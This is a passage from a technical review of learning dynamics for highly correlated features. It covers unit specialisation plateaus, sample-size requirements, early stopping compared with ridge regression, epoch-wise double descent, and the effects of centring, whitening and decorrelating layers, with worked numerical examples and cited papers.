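A calculation near the saddle gives how fast two units of equal length split. If the inputs were uncorrelated and the teacher directions had an overlap of 0.99, the gap between the units would grow by a factor of e (about 2.7) every 22 time units. With the correlated inputs of the example, this takes about 2,200 time units. Similarity slows the split both because the target hardly depends on the difference between the features and because the inputs hardly vary along it. Going from 1% to 99% of the full separation takes about 20,000 time units, whereas the linear regression learned 99% of its difference direction in 460.

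Repulsion can also come from the output layer. In *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, Tian (2025) analysed two-layer networks trained with squared error and weight decay, a penalty on large weights. (Grokking is a rise in test accuracy long after training accuracy has become perfect.) In his account, the output layer first fits the targets using random hidden features. Each hidden unit then learns nearly independently of the others, because the activations of different units are almost uncorrelated.

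Once units have learned something, their activations can become similar, and Tian's theorem on repulsion applies. The training signal for the hidden layer contains the inverse of the matrix of products between activations, with a small addition from weight decay. For two units whose centred activations f1 and f2 have equal variance and correlation c, and with negligible weight decay, the first unit's own activation in this signal gives way to a multiple of

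f1 − c·f2.

This is the part of f1 that f2 does not explain. With more units, the theorem measures similarity after removing most of what the other units explain, and the push always has the opposite sign to that similarity. Tian also proved that, for a family of arithmetic tasks, once the network has learned some features, the signal points only to the missing ones. But the repulsion theorem gives only the sign of the push, so it does not guarantee that two units will separate or establish how long they would take.

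### The plateau before units specialise

Physicists described the same two phases of training in the 1990s. Zhou, Barbier and Goldt (2026) recount in *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* that Saad and Solla (1995) studied the soft committee machine, a two-layer network whose output weights all stay at the same value. When the number of inputs is very large, the overlaps among student and teacher units are enough to describe training, and these overlaps follow a small set of differential equations.

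In these equations the error falls, stays almost constant for a long time, then falls again. During this plateau, every student unit has the same overlap with every teacher unit. The student units are interchangeable, so they all receive the same gradient, and a student network that started symmetric would stay on the plateau forever. In practice, the units start with slight differences, which grow exponentially until each unit matches a different teacher unit. The length of the plateau therefore increases with the logarithm of 1 divided by the starting difference. With more inputs, random starting weights give smaller differences in overlap, so the plateau slowly lengthens.

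Similar teacher units lengthen it much more. Inoue, Park and Okada, in *On-Line Learning Theory of Soft Committee Machines with Correlated Hidden Units*, solved the equations for two teacher units at an angle α and two student units with an S-shaped activation. The plateau grew roughly as 1/α³, so halving the angle made it about eight times longer. Near the saddle, they derived the speed at which the angle ψ between the student units opens:

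speed = c·ψ·sin²α,

where c hardly depends on α. At an overlap of 0.99, or 8 degrees, this speed is 54 times lower than at a right angle. The formula accounts for a factor of 1/α² rather than 1/α³. The extra factor may come from the units passing closer to the saddle when the teacher units are similar, or from how Inoue and colleagues measured the plateau: they counted any period in which the logarithm of the error fell more slowly than a fixed rate.

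The plateau also depends on the variance of the inputs. Yoshida and Okada (2020), in *Data-Dependence of Plateau Phenomenon in Learning with Neural Network*, extended the equations to inputs with any covariance matrix. When they reduced the variance of all inputs equally, the plateau became lower and longer. Its length grew faster than 1 divided by the variance, whereas training time in a linear network grows exactly in proportion to that ratio. They suggest that practitioners seldom notice plateaus, perhaps because they are low and long. The average input variance is about 0.11 for MNIST digits, compared with 15.9 for the small Iris dataset of flower measurements, where the plateau is easy to see.

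Yoshida and Okada also kept the average variance fixed and made half the directions more variable than the other half. This shortened the plateau, although it raises κ and would slow a linear model. The plateau probably shortened because their teacher units had random weights and so differed along both high- and low-variance directions. In the two-feature example, the teacher units differ only along the low-variance direction, and the spread of variances lengthens the plateau.

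Natural gradient descent almost eliminates the plateau. It multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much the student's output changes for each small change in the weights. When two student units are nearly identical, moving them apart in opposite directions hardly changes the output. The Fisher matrix is therefore almost zero in that direction, its inverse is huge, and natural gradient takes a large step exactly where ordinary gradient descent has stalled. Inoue and colleagues found that the angle then opens at a speed of

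2η·tan²(α/2)/ψ.

Here ψ is in the denominator, so the closer the units are, the faster they separate. Extending this formula to ψ = α, beyond the range where it is strictly valid, gives an opening time of about 1/η for any small α. This fits their results, in which the error curves for different teacher overlaps almost coincided at a low step size. Simulations with 1,000 inputs and random starting weights agreed.

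The method requires a step size that is small compared with the starting overlaps, and calculating the exact Fisher matrix requires knowing the input distribution. Calculating and inverting the matrix takes too much compute for large networks, so current preconditioners rely on approximations.

### Signs that units are stuck

A flat stretch in the loss curve is the classic sign that units have settled on the average, but when the features are similar, the loss there can be so low that training seems to have succeeded. Where the remaining errors occur is more informative. In the two-feature example, they all occur where x1 and x2 have opposite signs, so a small remaining loss that comes almost entirely from examples where two features disagree suggests that units have averaged them.

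Pinson (2026), in *It's not a Lottery, it's a Race*, trained a ReLU network on a two-class task made from CIFAR-10 images and calculated the cosine between the weight vectors of every pair of hidden units at several points in training. Groups of units gradually aligned with shared directions. In a simpler task with four clusters of points, units aligned at four different speeds, and each alignment finished just before a drop in the loss.

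Alignment is therefore a normal part of training. It is a warning only when units with cosines near 1 stay together while errors remain on the examples that separate the features. A network also hasn't necessarily failed if its units never match single teacher directions. Goldt, Advani and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks*, found that students with S-shaped units specialised, while ReLU students converged to solutions in which all student units overlapped with teacher units.

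A saddle and a local minimum look the same on a loss curve. One way to tell them apart is to push two aligned units slightly in opposite directions and continue training. The gap between the units will grow at a saddle, if the push has a component along the escape direction, and shrink at a strict local minimum. The test is slow in the two-feature example, where the gap takes more than 2,000 time units to grow by a factor of e.

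### What extra width does and does not fix

Extra hidden units help when the problem is an unlucky initialization. If the teacher directions are well separated, a wider student is more likely to start with at least one unit near each of them. Under the correlation loss, however, extra units don't help when the average of similar directions attracts every unit, because each unit moves there independently.

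Under squared error, extra units repel one another, but this does not necessarily shorten the plateau. *Soft Mode in the Dynamics of Over-realizable On-line Learning* (2021) examined student networks with more units than their teacher. The number of student units did not affect the error on the plateau, but the plateau's length was proportional to that number, with a step size that shrinks as units are added. With four student units and two teacher units, two student units eventually copied each teacher unit.

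If the teacher grows as well, specialisation takes longer still. Zhou and colleagues let the widths of both networks grow in proportion to the number of inputs, with random teacher directions. The student first learns the linear and quadratic parts of the target collectively, without any unit matching a particular teacher unit. Specialisation begins after a number of examples of order

k^r/(ln k)^(r−2),

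where r is the lowest degree above 2 that the activation contains. For r = 3, doubling the width requires nearly eight times as many examples, even though random directions in many dimensions are almost at right angles.

A wide network can also behave like a narrow one. *Simplicity bias and optimization threshold in two-layer ReLU networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2024) argues that when training starts from small weights and there are more examples than input dimensions, the hidden units soon gather into a few clusters. In its experiments, few of these clusters split later. This can help when labels are noisy, because the network fits the underlying trend instead of the noise. But *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2025) gives a simple dataset on which even networks with many more units than necessary never reach the lowest training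 loss.

The guarantee for two ReLU units does not extend to three. In *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections*, Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues (2026) constructed a teacher with two inputs and three ReLU units for which squared error has a bad local minimum for every student with three or more units. They also proved that with two inputs and positive output weights, the student units at any stationary point have at most twice as many distinct directions as the teacher has units, so any further units only duplicate those directions.

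A change of architecture removes this minimum. Zimmermann and colleagues added a linear skip connection, a set of trained weights that links the inputs directly to the output. A ReLU is half a straight line plus half an absolute value:

ReLU(s) = ½s + ½|s|.

The skip connection can fit the linear half, so the hidden units only have to match the absolute values. The linear half also gives a ReLU p = 1 and initially pulls all the units towards the average. With the skip connection, every local minimum with non-negative output weights fits the target exactly if the student has at least as many units as the teacher. The proof requires the teacher to have positive output weights and directions that all lie in one plane, as two features always do. It rules out bad minima but not slow saddles, so very similar features can still take a long time to separate.

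## How many examples are needed and when to stop training

Gradient descent on the two-feature regression eventually reaches the correct weights (1, 0) if it has unlimited examples and no noise in the targets. With a limited number of noisy examples, it converges to slightly different weights. The error is largest in the difference direction, which is also the direction gradient descent learns last.

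The target is now y = x1 + noise, where the noise has mean 0 and variance σ² and is independent of both features. The numerical examples use σ = 1, so half of the variance in y comes from the noise.

### Estimating the difference between the two weights

If training runs until the loss stops falling, gradient descent arrives at the least-squares weights, which fit the training examples best. Along an eigenvector of the covariance matrix with eigenvalue λ, finding the least-squares weight is the same as regressing on a single feature z with variance λ:

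estimated weight = correct weight + (sum of z × noise) / (sum of z²).

Over n examples the sum of z² is about nλ, so the estimate has variance σ²/(nλ). For the difference direction, λ = 1 − ρ. The difference w1 − w2 is √2 times the weight along that direction, so

variance of (w1 − w2) = 2σ²/(n(1−ρ)).

The correct difference is 1. To estimate it with a standard error of 0.1, we need 200 examples at ρ = 0, 20,000 at ρ = 0.99 and 200,000 at ρ = 0.999.

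These numbers are easier to understand when x1 and x2 are each +1 or −1. The target then depends only on the sum of the weights when the features agree, so the difference between the weights has to be estimated from examples where they disagree. Each of those measures the difference with noise of variance σ², so with σ² = 1, a standard error of 0.1 takes 100 disagreements. The features disagree in a fraction (1−ρ)/2 of the examples, so getting 100 disagreements takes, on average, 200 examples at ρ = 0, 20,000 at 0.99 and 200,000 at 0.999.

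If the noise is Gaussian, the Cramér–Rao bound sets the same minimum variance for every method whose estimates are correct on average. A better optimiser can reach the least-squares weights sooner but cannot make them more accurate.

### Which goal needs which sample size

Predicting well on data like the training data needs far fewer examples. The excess loss is the loss above σ²/2, the minimum that the noise allows. Each direction adds half its eigenvalue times its squared weight error, which averages ½ × λ × σ²/(nλ) = σ²/(2n). The two directions together therefore give an average excess loss of σ²/n, however similar the features are.

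On decorrelated data, where both directions have variance 1, λ does not cancel and the excess loss is σ²/(n(1−ρ²)). This is larger by a factor of exactly 1/(1−ρ²), the variance inflation factor, which is about 50 at ρ = 0.99. The table gives the number of examples needed for four goals with σ = 1. The formulas assume that n is much larger than the number of features, so the entry of 8 is only approximate.

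| Goal | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.99 | ρ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess loss of 0.01 on data like the training data | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Excess loss of 0.01 on decorrelated data | 100 | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| 98% chance that x1 gets the larger weight | 8 | 800 | 8,000 |
| Standard error of 0.1 for w1 − w2 | 200 | 20,000 | 200,000 |

The first row is enough if the correlation will hold wherever the model is used, and the second applies if it may break. The third row is for someone who only wants to know which feature matters more, and the fourth is for someone who wants to interpret the weights themselves.

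With too few examples, learning the difference direction makes the model worse. A model that leaves its weight along that direction at zero has a squared error of ½ there, while the least-squares weights have an expected squared error of σ²/(n(1−ρ)). At ρ = 0.99, the two errors are equal at 200 examples. With fewer examples, a model that averages the two features does better on both kinds of test data than one trained to convergence.

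### The best time to stop

Stopping early is a compromise between these two models. Under gradient flow from zero, the weight along a direction reaches a fraction 1 − exp(−λt) of its least-squares value by time t. If the correct weight is w, the expected squared error is

w²·exp(−2λt) + (1 − exp(−λt))²·σ²/(nλ).

The first term is the part of the correct weight that the model has not learned yet, and it shrinks with time. The second is the noise that it has learned, and it grows. To find the minimum, write q for exp(−λt) and set the derivative with respect to q to zero:

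w²q = (1 − q)·σ²/(nλ), so q = 1/(1 + nλw²/σ²).

The best stopping time and the error that remains are therefore

t = (1/λ)·ln(1 + nλw²/σ²) and w²/(1 + nλw²/σ²).

Q = nλw²/σ² is the squared correct weight divided by the variance of its least-squares estimate. Training to convergence instead of stopping at the best time multiplies the error by 1 + 1/Q, so stopping early matters a great deal when Q is below 1 and very little when Q is above 10.

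In the running example, w² = ½ and λ = 1 − ρ for the difference direction. The table shows squared errors in that direction for 200 examples and σ = 1. A model that never learns the direction has an error of 0.5.

| Similarity ρ | Best stopping time | Error at that time | Error at convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 24 | 0.045 | 0.05 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.999 | 95 | 0.45 | 5 |
| 0.9999 | 99.5 | 0.495 | 50 |

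As the features become identical, the best stopping time approaches nw²/σ², which is 100 here, even though the time needed to learn the direction goes to infinity. At small λ, training for time t adds noise with variance t²λσ²/n, while learning the correct weight reduces the error by about 2λw²t. Both are proportional to λ, so λ cancels out of the best stopping time. The remaining error approaches w² because the model learns almost nothing about the difference between the features. The exact stopping time then makes little difference, as long as training does not run far longer.

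More examples justify longer training. At ρ = 0.99, the best stopping time rises from 69 with 200 examples to about 240 with 2,000 and 460 with 20,000. Without noise, gradient flow would also need a time of 460 to learn 99% of the difference direction, so there is almost no reason to stop early with 20,000 examples.

This stopping time also works for the common direction. With 200 examples, the common direction's best stopping time is only 2.7, but its Q is 199, so training it to convergence raises its error by just 0.5%.

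### Choosing the time in practice

The formula contains w² and σ², which are usually unknown. If there are many more examples than features, twice the training loss is a reasonable estimate of σ² once the model has learned the common direction. Estimating w² requires an assumption, such as that one of the features carries the whole effect. In that case, the correct weights have equally large components along the common and difference directions, so we can estimate the size of the difference component from the common component, which the model learns early.

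The usual alternative is to stop when the loss on held-out validation data starts to rise, but this works badly for similar features if the validation data have the same correlation as the training data. At ρ = 0.99 with 200 training examples, training from the point where the model has learned only the average of the features to the best stopping point lowers the validation loss by about 0.00125, from slightly above 0.5. Detecting that improvement at two standard errors takes about 6,400 validation examples. On decorrelated validation data, the improvement is 0.125, and fewer than 100 examples are enough.

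### Early stopping and ridge regression

Ridge regression, which Hoerl and Kennard introduced in 1970 for highly correlated features, limits the weights with a penalty instead of by stopping training early. It minimises the training loss plus ½r(w1² + w2²), where r sets the strength of the penalty. Along a direction with eigenvalue λ, ridge regression keeps a fraction λ/(λ + r) of the least-squares weight and gradient flow stopped at time t keeps 1 − exp(−λt), so both shrink the weights most along low-variance directions.

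The best penalty for a direction is r = σ²/(nw²), which does not depend on λ. The same penalty is therefore best for several directions if their correct weights are equally large, as they are in the running example. With 200 examples, the best r is 0.01. Its reciprocal, 100, is the limit that the best stopping time approached in the table.

Early stopping is almost as accurate as ridge regression. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, proved that for any set of features, the expected weight error of gradient flow at time t = 1/r is at most 1.69 times that of ridge with penalty r. The proof compares the two methods in each direction separately. With x = λt, the unlearned fraction exp(−x) is at most ridge's 1/(1 + x), and the learned fraction 1 − exp(−x) is at most 1.2985 times ridge's x/(1 + x). Squaring 1.2985 gives the factor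 of 1.69. If each method uses its best setting and the correct weights have no preferred direction, the factor is at most 1.22. In a simulation with 500 examples and 1,000 uncorrelated features, it was 1.004.

For some targets, early stopping is clearly better than ridge regression. *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression* (2025) shows that when the training inputs are fixed, gradient descent is never worse than ridge by more than a constant factor, and can be much better if the correct weights lie mainly in high-variance directions. For example, suppose the target is the average of x1 and x2 plus noise, again with 200 examples and ρ = 0.99. Gradient flow can learn the common direction almost completely before it fits much noise in the difference direction. A ridge penalty strong enough to suppress that noise also shrinks the common direction. The best weight error is about 0.0028 with early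 stopping and 0.0066 with ridge.

*Minimax Optimal Early-Stopped Gradient Descent for Gaussian Mixture Classification* (2026) proves that early stopping is also statistically optimal for classifying points from two Gaussian clusters if the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix fall quickly and without large gaps, for example exponentially. Two nearly identical features produce such a gap, between eigenvalues of 1.99 and 0.01, but in a large dataset many eigenvalues in between may fill it.

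### Many features and few examples

Advani, Saxe and Sompolinsky (2020), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, applied the same analysis to linear models with many inputs. The directions with the smallest non-zero eigenvalues are learned last and pick up the most noise, so early stopping works by ending training before the model fits most of that noise. Stopping each direction at its own best time would match the best ridge penalty exactly. In their example, a single stopping time for all directions came within 3% of it.

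In their model the features are uncorrelated, and small eigenvalues arise only because there are few examples. The problem is worst when the number of examples equals the number of inputs, since some eigenvalues are then arbitrarily close to zero. With fewer examples than inputs, many eigenvalues are exactly zero. The weights pick up no noise in those directions but keep their starting values, so small starting weights are important when data are scarce. Two identical features are also safer than two nearly identical ones if training is never stopped, because the weights pick up no noise in the difference direction. With 200 examples, the squared error in that direction stays at 0.5 when ρ = 1 but reaches 5 when ρ = 0.999.

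The training loss does not show when a model starts fitting noise. Advani and colleagues calculated that the time needed to fit the training examples to a given accuracy grows only with the logarithm of the noise variance, so fitting noise looks much like fitting a real pattern.

They also trained ReLU networks of different widths on 300 noisy examples generated by a network with 30 hidden units, keeping the first layer random and training only the output weights. Overfitting peaked at about 300 hidden units, where the number of trained weights equals the number of examples. When training stopped at the best time, the widest network, with 16,326 hidden units, had the lowest test error. After much longer training, the best width was only about 60. The best width for noisy data can therefore depend on when training stops.

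### Test error that falls, rises and falls again

Stopping at the first rise in test error can be too early. In epoch-wise double descent, the test error falls, rises and then falls again as training continues. Pezeshki, Mitra and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-scale Feature Learning Dynamics*, explain this with a linear model that learns one group of features quickly and another slowly. The fast features first reduce the test error and then begin to fit noise, which raises it. The error falls again as the model learns the slow features.

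The stopping formula shows when this can happen. For example, one fast and one slow direction might each contribute 1 to the variance of the target, both with Q = 2. If their speeds are far enough apart, the mean squared test error (not counting the noise in the test targets) starts at 2 and falls to 1.33 as the model learns the fast direction. It rises to 1.5 as the model fits noise in that direction, falls to 0.83 as the model learns the slow direction, and ends at 1. Stopping at the first minimum would leave a model that had learned nothing about the slow direction.

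The running example has no visible second descent. At ρ = 0.99 the difference direction contributes only 0.005 to the variance of the target and the common direction contributes 0.995, and with 200 examples the common direction fits almost no noise. In the model of Pezeshki and colleagues, by contrast, the target depends as strongly on the slow features as on the fast ones.

An experiment compared the theory with a ResNet-18, a standard image network, trained on CIFAR-10 with 15% of the labels randomly replaced by wrong ones. With a weak penalty on large weights, the test error showed a double descent, as in the linear model. With an intermediate penalty, the error fell once and then rose, because learning slow features requires large weights, which the penalty prevents. The similarity between the curves supports the explanation, but the experiment did not identify slow features inside the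 ResNet, so its second descent could have another cause.

The linear curves use a ratio of 100 between the scales of the fast and slow features. The paper describes the fast features as learning 100 times faster, but in its equations the speed depends on the square of the scale, so the factor is 10,000. Two features would need a similarity of about 0.9998 for their learning speeds to differ by that factor. At a scale ratio of 100,000, the second descent disappears because the model practically never learns the slow features.

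*Towards Understanding Epoch-wise Double descent in Two-layer Linear Neural Networks* (2024) derives necessary conditions for double descent and finds a cause in two-layer linear networks that does not exist with one layer.

### What a strong common direction does for the test error

Too few examples can also cause errors when the targets contain no noise. Watanabe and colleagues, whose two-phase training dynamics came up in connection with linear networks, derived the final test error for n examples with d inputs, where n is smaller than d. As before, k is the size of the spike, the one input direction with extra variance, and A is its alignment with the correct weight vector, which has length 1. The other directions have variance v. For a two-layer linear network that starts from very small weights and trains to convergence, the mean squared error approaches

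v(1 − n/d) × [1 − A² + A²(1 + k)/(1 + kn/d)²]

as n and d grow in proportion.

The term 1 − A² comes from the part of the target that does not depend on the spike. The network leaves a fraction 1 − n/d of this part's variance unexplained, however large the spike is. Only the last term depends on k.

For instance, with three times as many inputs as examples and k = 20, the error is 67% of the target's variance if the target is unrelated to the spike (A = 0), 9% if A = 0.5 and 1% if A = 1. Even when the overall error is 9%, the network misses 67% of the variance outside the spike, the same share as without a spike. If the spike is what many features have in common, the formula means that a strong common direction lowers the overall error without helping the network learn what sets the features apart.

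Watanabe and colleagues checked the formula on networks with 3,000 inputs and 3,000 hidden units, varying the number of examples, the spike size and the alignment. The averages over ten runs closely matched the theory. The formula assumes that the spike's size stays fixed as the number of inputs grows. A spike of size 20 spread evenly over 3,000 features gives any two of them a correlation of less than 0.01, so the simulations do not cover thousands of nearly identical features. The formula also leaves out label noise, which would make the error peak when n is close to d instead of falling to zero.

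### Training in a single pass

Everything so far assumes that gradient descent can go through the same examples repeatedly. With large datasets, training is often limited to a single pass of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights after each example or small batch. Each step then requires new examples, so training that takes more steps also needs more data.

*Accelerating Single-Pass SGD for Generalized Linear Prediction* (2026) reviews upper bounds on the number of examples needed. One bound, apart from a common factor, is the sum of an optimisation term κ and a statistical term σ²/ε, where ε is the target excess loss on data like the training data. With ρ = 0.99 and σ = 1, κ is 199. At ε = 0.01 the statistical term is 100, so the similarity of the features affects the bound considerably. At ε = 0.0001 the statistical term is 10,000, so similarity has little effect.

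This changes if the goal is to tell the features apart. Reaching a given loss on decorrelated data requires multiplying ε by about 1 − ρ, so the statistical term also grows in proportion to 1/(1 − ρ).

Whether the optimisation term is avoidable depends on the data. If x1 and x2 are +1 or −1 and there is no noise, a model can learn the difference direction only from examples where the features disagree. The first of these arrives after 2/(1−ρ) examples on average, which is exactly κ + 1, or 200 at ρ = 0.99. Any method needs about 920 examples for a 99% chance of seeing at least one. With Gaussian features and no noise, however, nearly all of the examples SGD needs are avoidable, because two are enough to solve for both weights exactly. With a step size of one sixth, single-pass SGD needs about 2,800 examples to reduce the error in the difference direction a hundredfold. It needs this many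 because its step size has to stay below about a third to be stable.

### Learning a direction through a nonlinear unit

When the target is a nonlinear function of a single input direction, a hidden unit first has to find that direction. *Learning a Single Index Model from Anisotropic Data* (2025) gives an upper bound on how many examples ordinary SGD needs to find it when the inputs have unequal variances. The bound depends on the ratio of the standard deviation along the target direction to the square root of the total variance. If most of the variance lies in a few directions, the required number of examples can be far below the number of input features. In the two-feature example, this ratio is almost 1 for the common direction, 0.71 for x1 and only 0.07 for the difference direction. Strong correlation between the features therefore helps SGD find the common direction but not the difference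 direction.

Mousavi-Hosseini, Wu and colleagues found in *Gradient-Based Feature Learning under Structured Data* (2023) that unequal variances can also stop a unit from learning at all. They studied a ReLU unit of fixed length and a target whose lowest Hermite degree p is at least 3. Even with unlimited examples and a moderately large spike pointing exactly along the target direction, the unit almost always stays nearly at right angles to it. Turning towards the spike would increase the unit's average squared output, which would raise the squared-error loss by more than the better match with the target would lower it. Scaling the unit's weights according to the variance of its input, much as batch normalisation does, solves the problem.

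With this scaling, a large spike that is well aligned with the target reduces the number of examples needed from order d^p to little more than order d³, regardless of p. Any kernel method that treats all input directions alike needs more examples than this, including those using the kernels of very wide, fully connected networks. Multiplying the gradient by the inverse of the covariance matrix reduces the number further, to little more than order d.

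## Changing the data: centring, whitening and examples where the features differ

The easiest remedies rescale the existing data so that the inputs vary as much along the difference direction as along the common direction. This speeds up training, but only new examples can add information about how the features differ.

### Centring

As in the two-feature example, a shared non-zero mean slows training, and the effect grows with the number of features. Suppose N uncorrelated inputs each have variance 1 and mean m. Their second-moment matrix is

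I + m²J,

where every entry of J is 1. J multiplies the vector (1, 1, …, 1) by N and turns every vector at right angles to it into zero, so the matrix has one eigenvalue of 1 + Nm² and N − 1 eigenvalues of 1. With 1,000 inputs and a mean of 1, κ is 1,001. Subtracting each feature's mean over the training set brings κ down to 1.

Centring takes one pass through the data. Test inputs also need the training means subtracted, and the model needs a trained constant in its output to make up for the shift. The main drawback is that centring uses more memory when a table consists mostly of zeros, such as word counts, because it turns the zeros into other numbers that the computer has to store.

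Positive correlations among many features also create one large eigenvalue, which ordinary centring does not remove. Halkjær and Winther therefore proposed double centring, which also subtracts from each example the average of its own features and supplies that average as an extra input so that no information is lost. For N standardised features with pairwise correlation c, the variance along the shared direction is about Nc, but the variance of their average is only about c. In the earlier case of 1,000 features with pairwise correlations of 0.5, double centring reduces κ from 1,001 to about 1.001, excluding one direction in which the new inputs do not vary.

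Double centring helps little with a pair of near-copies. At ρ = 0.99 it only halves κ, to 99.5, because the variance along the difference direction is still 0.01. Halkjær and Winther note that it does harm when the features are uncorrelated. The extra input then has a variance of only 1/N, so κ rises from 1 to N.

### Recoding two features as a sum and a difference

Someone who knows which two features are near-copies can replace them with

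s = (x1 + x2)/√(2(1+ρ)) and d = (x1 − x2)/√(2(1−ρ)).

The sum and the difference are uncorrelated because x1 and x2 have equal variances, and the denominators give both a variance of 1, so κ is 1. At ρ = 0.99, the target x1 becomes 0.997s + 0.071d, and gradient descent with step size 1 finds these weights in one step. With the original features, it took 458 steps to reduce the error a hundredfold.

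Rescaling works only after x1 and x2 have been recoded as their sum and difference. The original features already have equal variances, so there is nothing to rescale, but the variance of the sum is 199 times that of the difference.

The same idea works for larger groups if one looks at the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue. In the earlier example where x3 was (x1 + x2)/√2 plus a little noise, replacing x3 with x3 − (x1 + x2)/√2 and rescaling the result to variance 1 reduces κ from 402 to 1. Recoding takes almost no computation, but with thousands of features nobody can work out every such combination by hand.

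### Whitening

Whitening recodes all the features at once. If the columns of U are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix Σ, and the diagonal matrix Λ holds the eigenvalues, the whitened inputs are

z = Λ^(−1/2) Uᵀ x.

Uᵀ rotates the centred inputs onto the eigenvectors, and Λ^(−1/2) divides each rotated input by its standard deviation. The result z has covariance Λ^(−1/2)UᵀΣUΛ^(−1/2) = I, so κ is 1 whatever the correlations were, as long as no eigenvalue is zero. For the two features, z is (s, d).

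A variant called ZCA whitening rotates the result back with U, so whitened images still look like images. At ρ = 0.99, it replaces x1 with 5.35x1 − 4.65x2. Whitening D features requires a D × D matrix and on the order of D³ operations, so it takes little computation for hundreds of features but a great deal for tens of thousands.

The large opposite weights, 5.35 and −4.65, amplify measurement noise. Suppose an instrument records each feature with an independent error of variance 0.01. This error makes up 0.5% of the recorded variance along the common direction but half of it along the difference direction. Whitening multiplies the difference direction by 7 and the common direction by 0.7. The shares of error stay the same, but gradient descent now fits the noisy difference direction as fast as the common direction.

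Noise in the targets causes a similar problem, because whitening removes the protection that early stopping gave. With 200 examples and σ = 1, the best stopping time on the original features leaves a weight error of about 0.25. After whitening, both directions learn at the same speed, so stopping early enough to keep noise out of the difference direction also leaves the common direction only partly learned. The best stopping time then leaves an error of 0.33, measured in the original weights. With 20,000 examples, the best error is about 0.005 with or without whitening, so whitening only speeds up training.

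The usual safeguard is to divide by √(λ + ε) instead of √λ, where ε is a small constant. With ε = 0.01, κ still falls from 199 to about 2, and whitening stretches the difference direction by a factor of about 7 instead of 10.

### Whether whitening helps or hurts new predictions

Wadia, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Whitening and Second Order Optimization Both Make Information in the Dataset Unusable*, showed that whitening can make a network worse at predicting new examples. Their argument covers any network whose first layer connects to every input and starts from random weights with no preferred direction. If the columns of X are the examples and Z = WX is the output of the first layer's weights, each step of gradient descent changes Z by

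−η (∂L/∂Z) XᵀX,

where L is the loss. The inputs therefore affect training only through their Gram matrix, XᵀX. Similarly, they affect test predictions only through the inner products between training and test examples.

Computing the whitening from the training and test examples together makes the Gram matrix the identity if there are no more examples than input dimensions. Every example is then orthogonal to every other, so nothing the network learns from one example helps it with another. People normally compute the whitening from the training examples alone, which leaves some overlap with the test examples, but the network can still only interpolate between training examples. The theory predicts that whitening does little harm when examples greatly outnumber dimensions.

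Wadia and colleagues tested whitening on CIFAR-10 images. They trained a linear model on 512 features from an untrained convolutional network, using between 128 and 5,120 examples and stopping at the lowest validation error. With whitening computed from all the data, the model did no better than guessing when there were fewer examples than features. With whitening computed from the training data alone, it learned something, but its best test error was worse than without whitening. On MNIST digits, which have 784 pixels but vary in only about 276 directions, networks trained on fully whitened data failed until the dataset passed 276 images.

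The damage from whitening persisted at larger dataset sizes than the theory suggests. In fully connected networks with 3,072 pixel values as inputs, a 20% gap in performance remained at the largest CIFAR-10 size, where there were roughly ten or more times as many examples as inputs. Whitening also sped up training, which needed up to about a hundred times fewer passes through the data. These networks trained until they reached a fixed training accuracy, so early stopping could not have limited the damage from noisy directions. But a convolutional network that stopped at its best validation score also did worse with whitening.

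In these experiments, the test images came from the same distribution as the training images. Whitening looks better when the correlations change. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, studied linear classifiers trained on features from a finished network. On separable data, gradient descent converges towards the classifier with the largest margin. In whitened coordinates, with weight v_k along direction k, that classifier minimises

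Σ v_k²/λ_k,

subject to classifying every example with a margin of at least 1. Using a low-variance direction is therefore expensive, and the classifier prefers a high-variance feature even if it is the wrong one. Whitening sets every λ_k to 1 and removes this preference.

One simulation has 1,000 examples, a correct feature, a wrong feature that agrees with the label 90% of the time and is five times as large, and many noise features. In the test data, the wrong feature no longer predicts the label. With fewer noise features than examples, whitening gave nearly perfect accuracy even on the worst combination of label and wrong feature, while the ordinary classifier did much worse. A theorem gives the limiting weights when noise features outnumber examples. With the simulation's values, these weights make the correct feature contribute about 46 times as much to the output as the wrong one.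 However, the correlation between the two features is only about 0.79, so the simulation tests features that differ in scale more than features that are nearly identical.

The theorem also shows that whitening fails as the number of noise features approaches the number of examples. The sample covariance matrix then has eigenvalues close to zero, and whitening greatly inflates the corresponding directions, so the weights on the noise grow without limit. Holstege and colleagues reduce the problem with a shrinkage estimator, which corrects each sample eigenvalue for the error caused by having few examples.

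Wadia et al. and Holstege et al. agree that whitening gives low-variance directions as much influence as high-variance ones. This helps if the low-variance directions contain useful information and hurts if they contain mostly noise.

In *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, Sarawatula and Klindt (2025) whitened the internal activations of two language models before training sparse autoencoders, which describe each activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. Averaged over 24 pairs of runs with ReLU autoencoders, the accuracy of predicting a property of the text from a single feature rose from 75.7% to 81.2%, but the share of the variance that the autoencoders reproduced fell from 81.3% to 77.2%. Sarawatula and Klindt suggest that whitening made the autoencoders use capacity on noisy directions.

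### Normalising and decorrelating hidden layers

Whitening the inputs does not keep a network's hidden features uncorrelated. Each layer creates new correlations, and they change as the weights change.

Batch normalisation, the most common remedy, works on one hidden unit at a time. It subtracts the unit's mean over the current batch of examples, divides by its standard deviation, and then applies a trained scale and shift. This removes non-zero means, including the positive means of ReLU outputs. It takes little computation, but small batches make the estimated means and variances noisy. It also leaves correlations between units unchanged, so two hidden units with a correlation of 0.99 still have a κ of 199.

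A decorrelating layer multiplies the hidden features x by a square matrix M before passing them on. Offergeld and Ahmad (2024), in *Correlations Are Ruining Your Gradient Descent*, update M after each example by

M ← M − η_M (zzᵀ − I)M, where z = Mx.

If two entries of z tend to have the same sign, the update subtracts some of each from the other. The average update to M is zero when the second-moment matrix of z is the identity.

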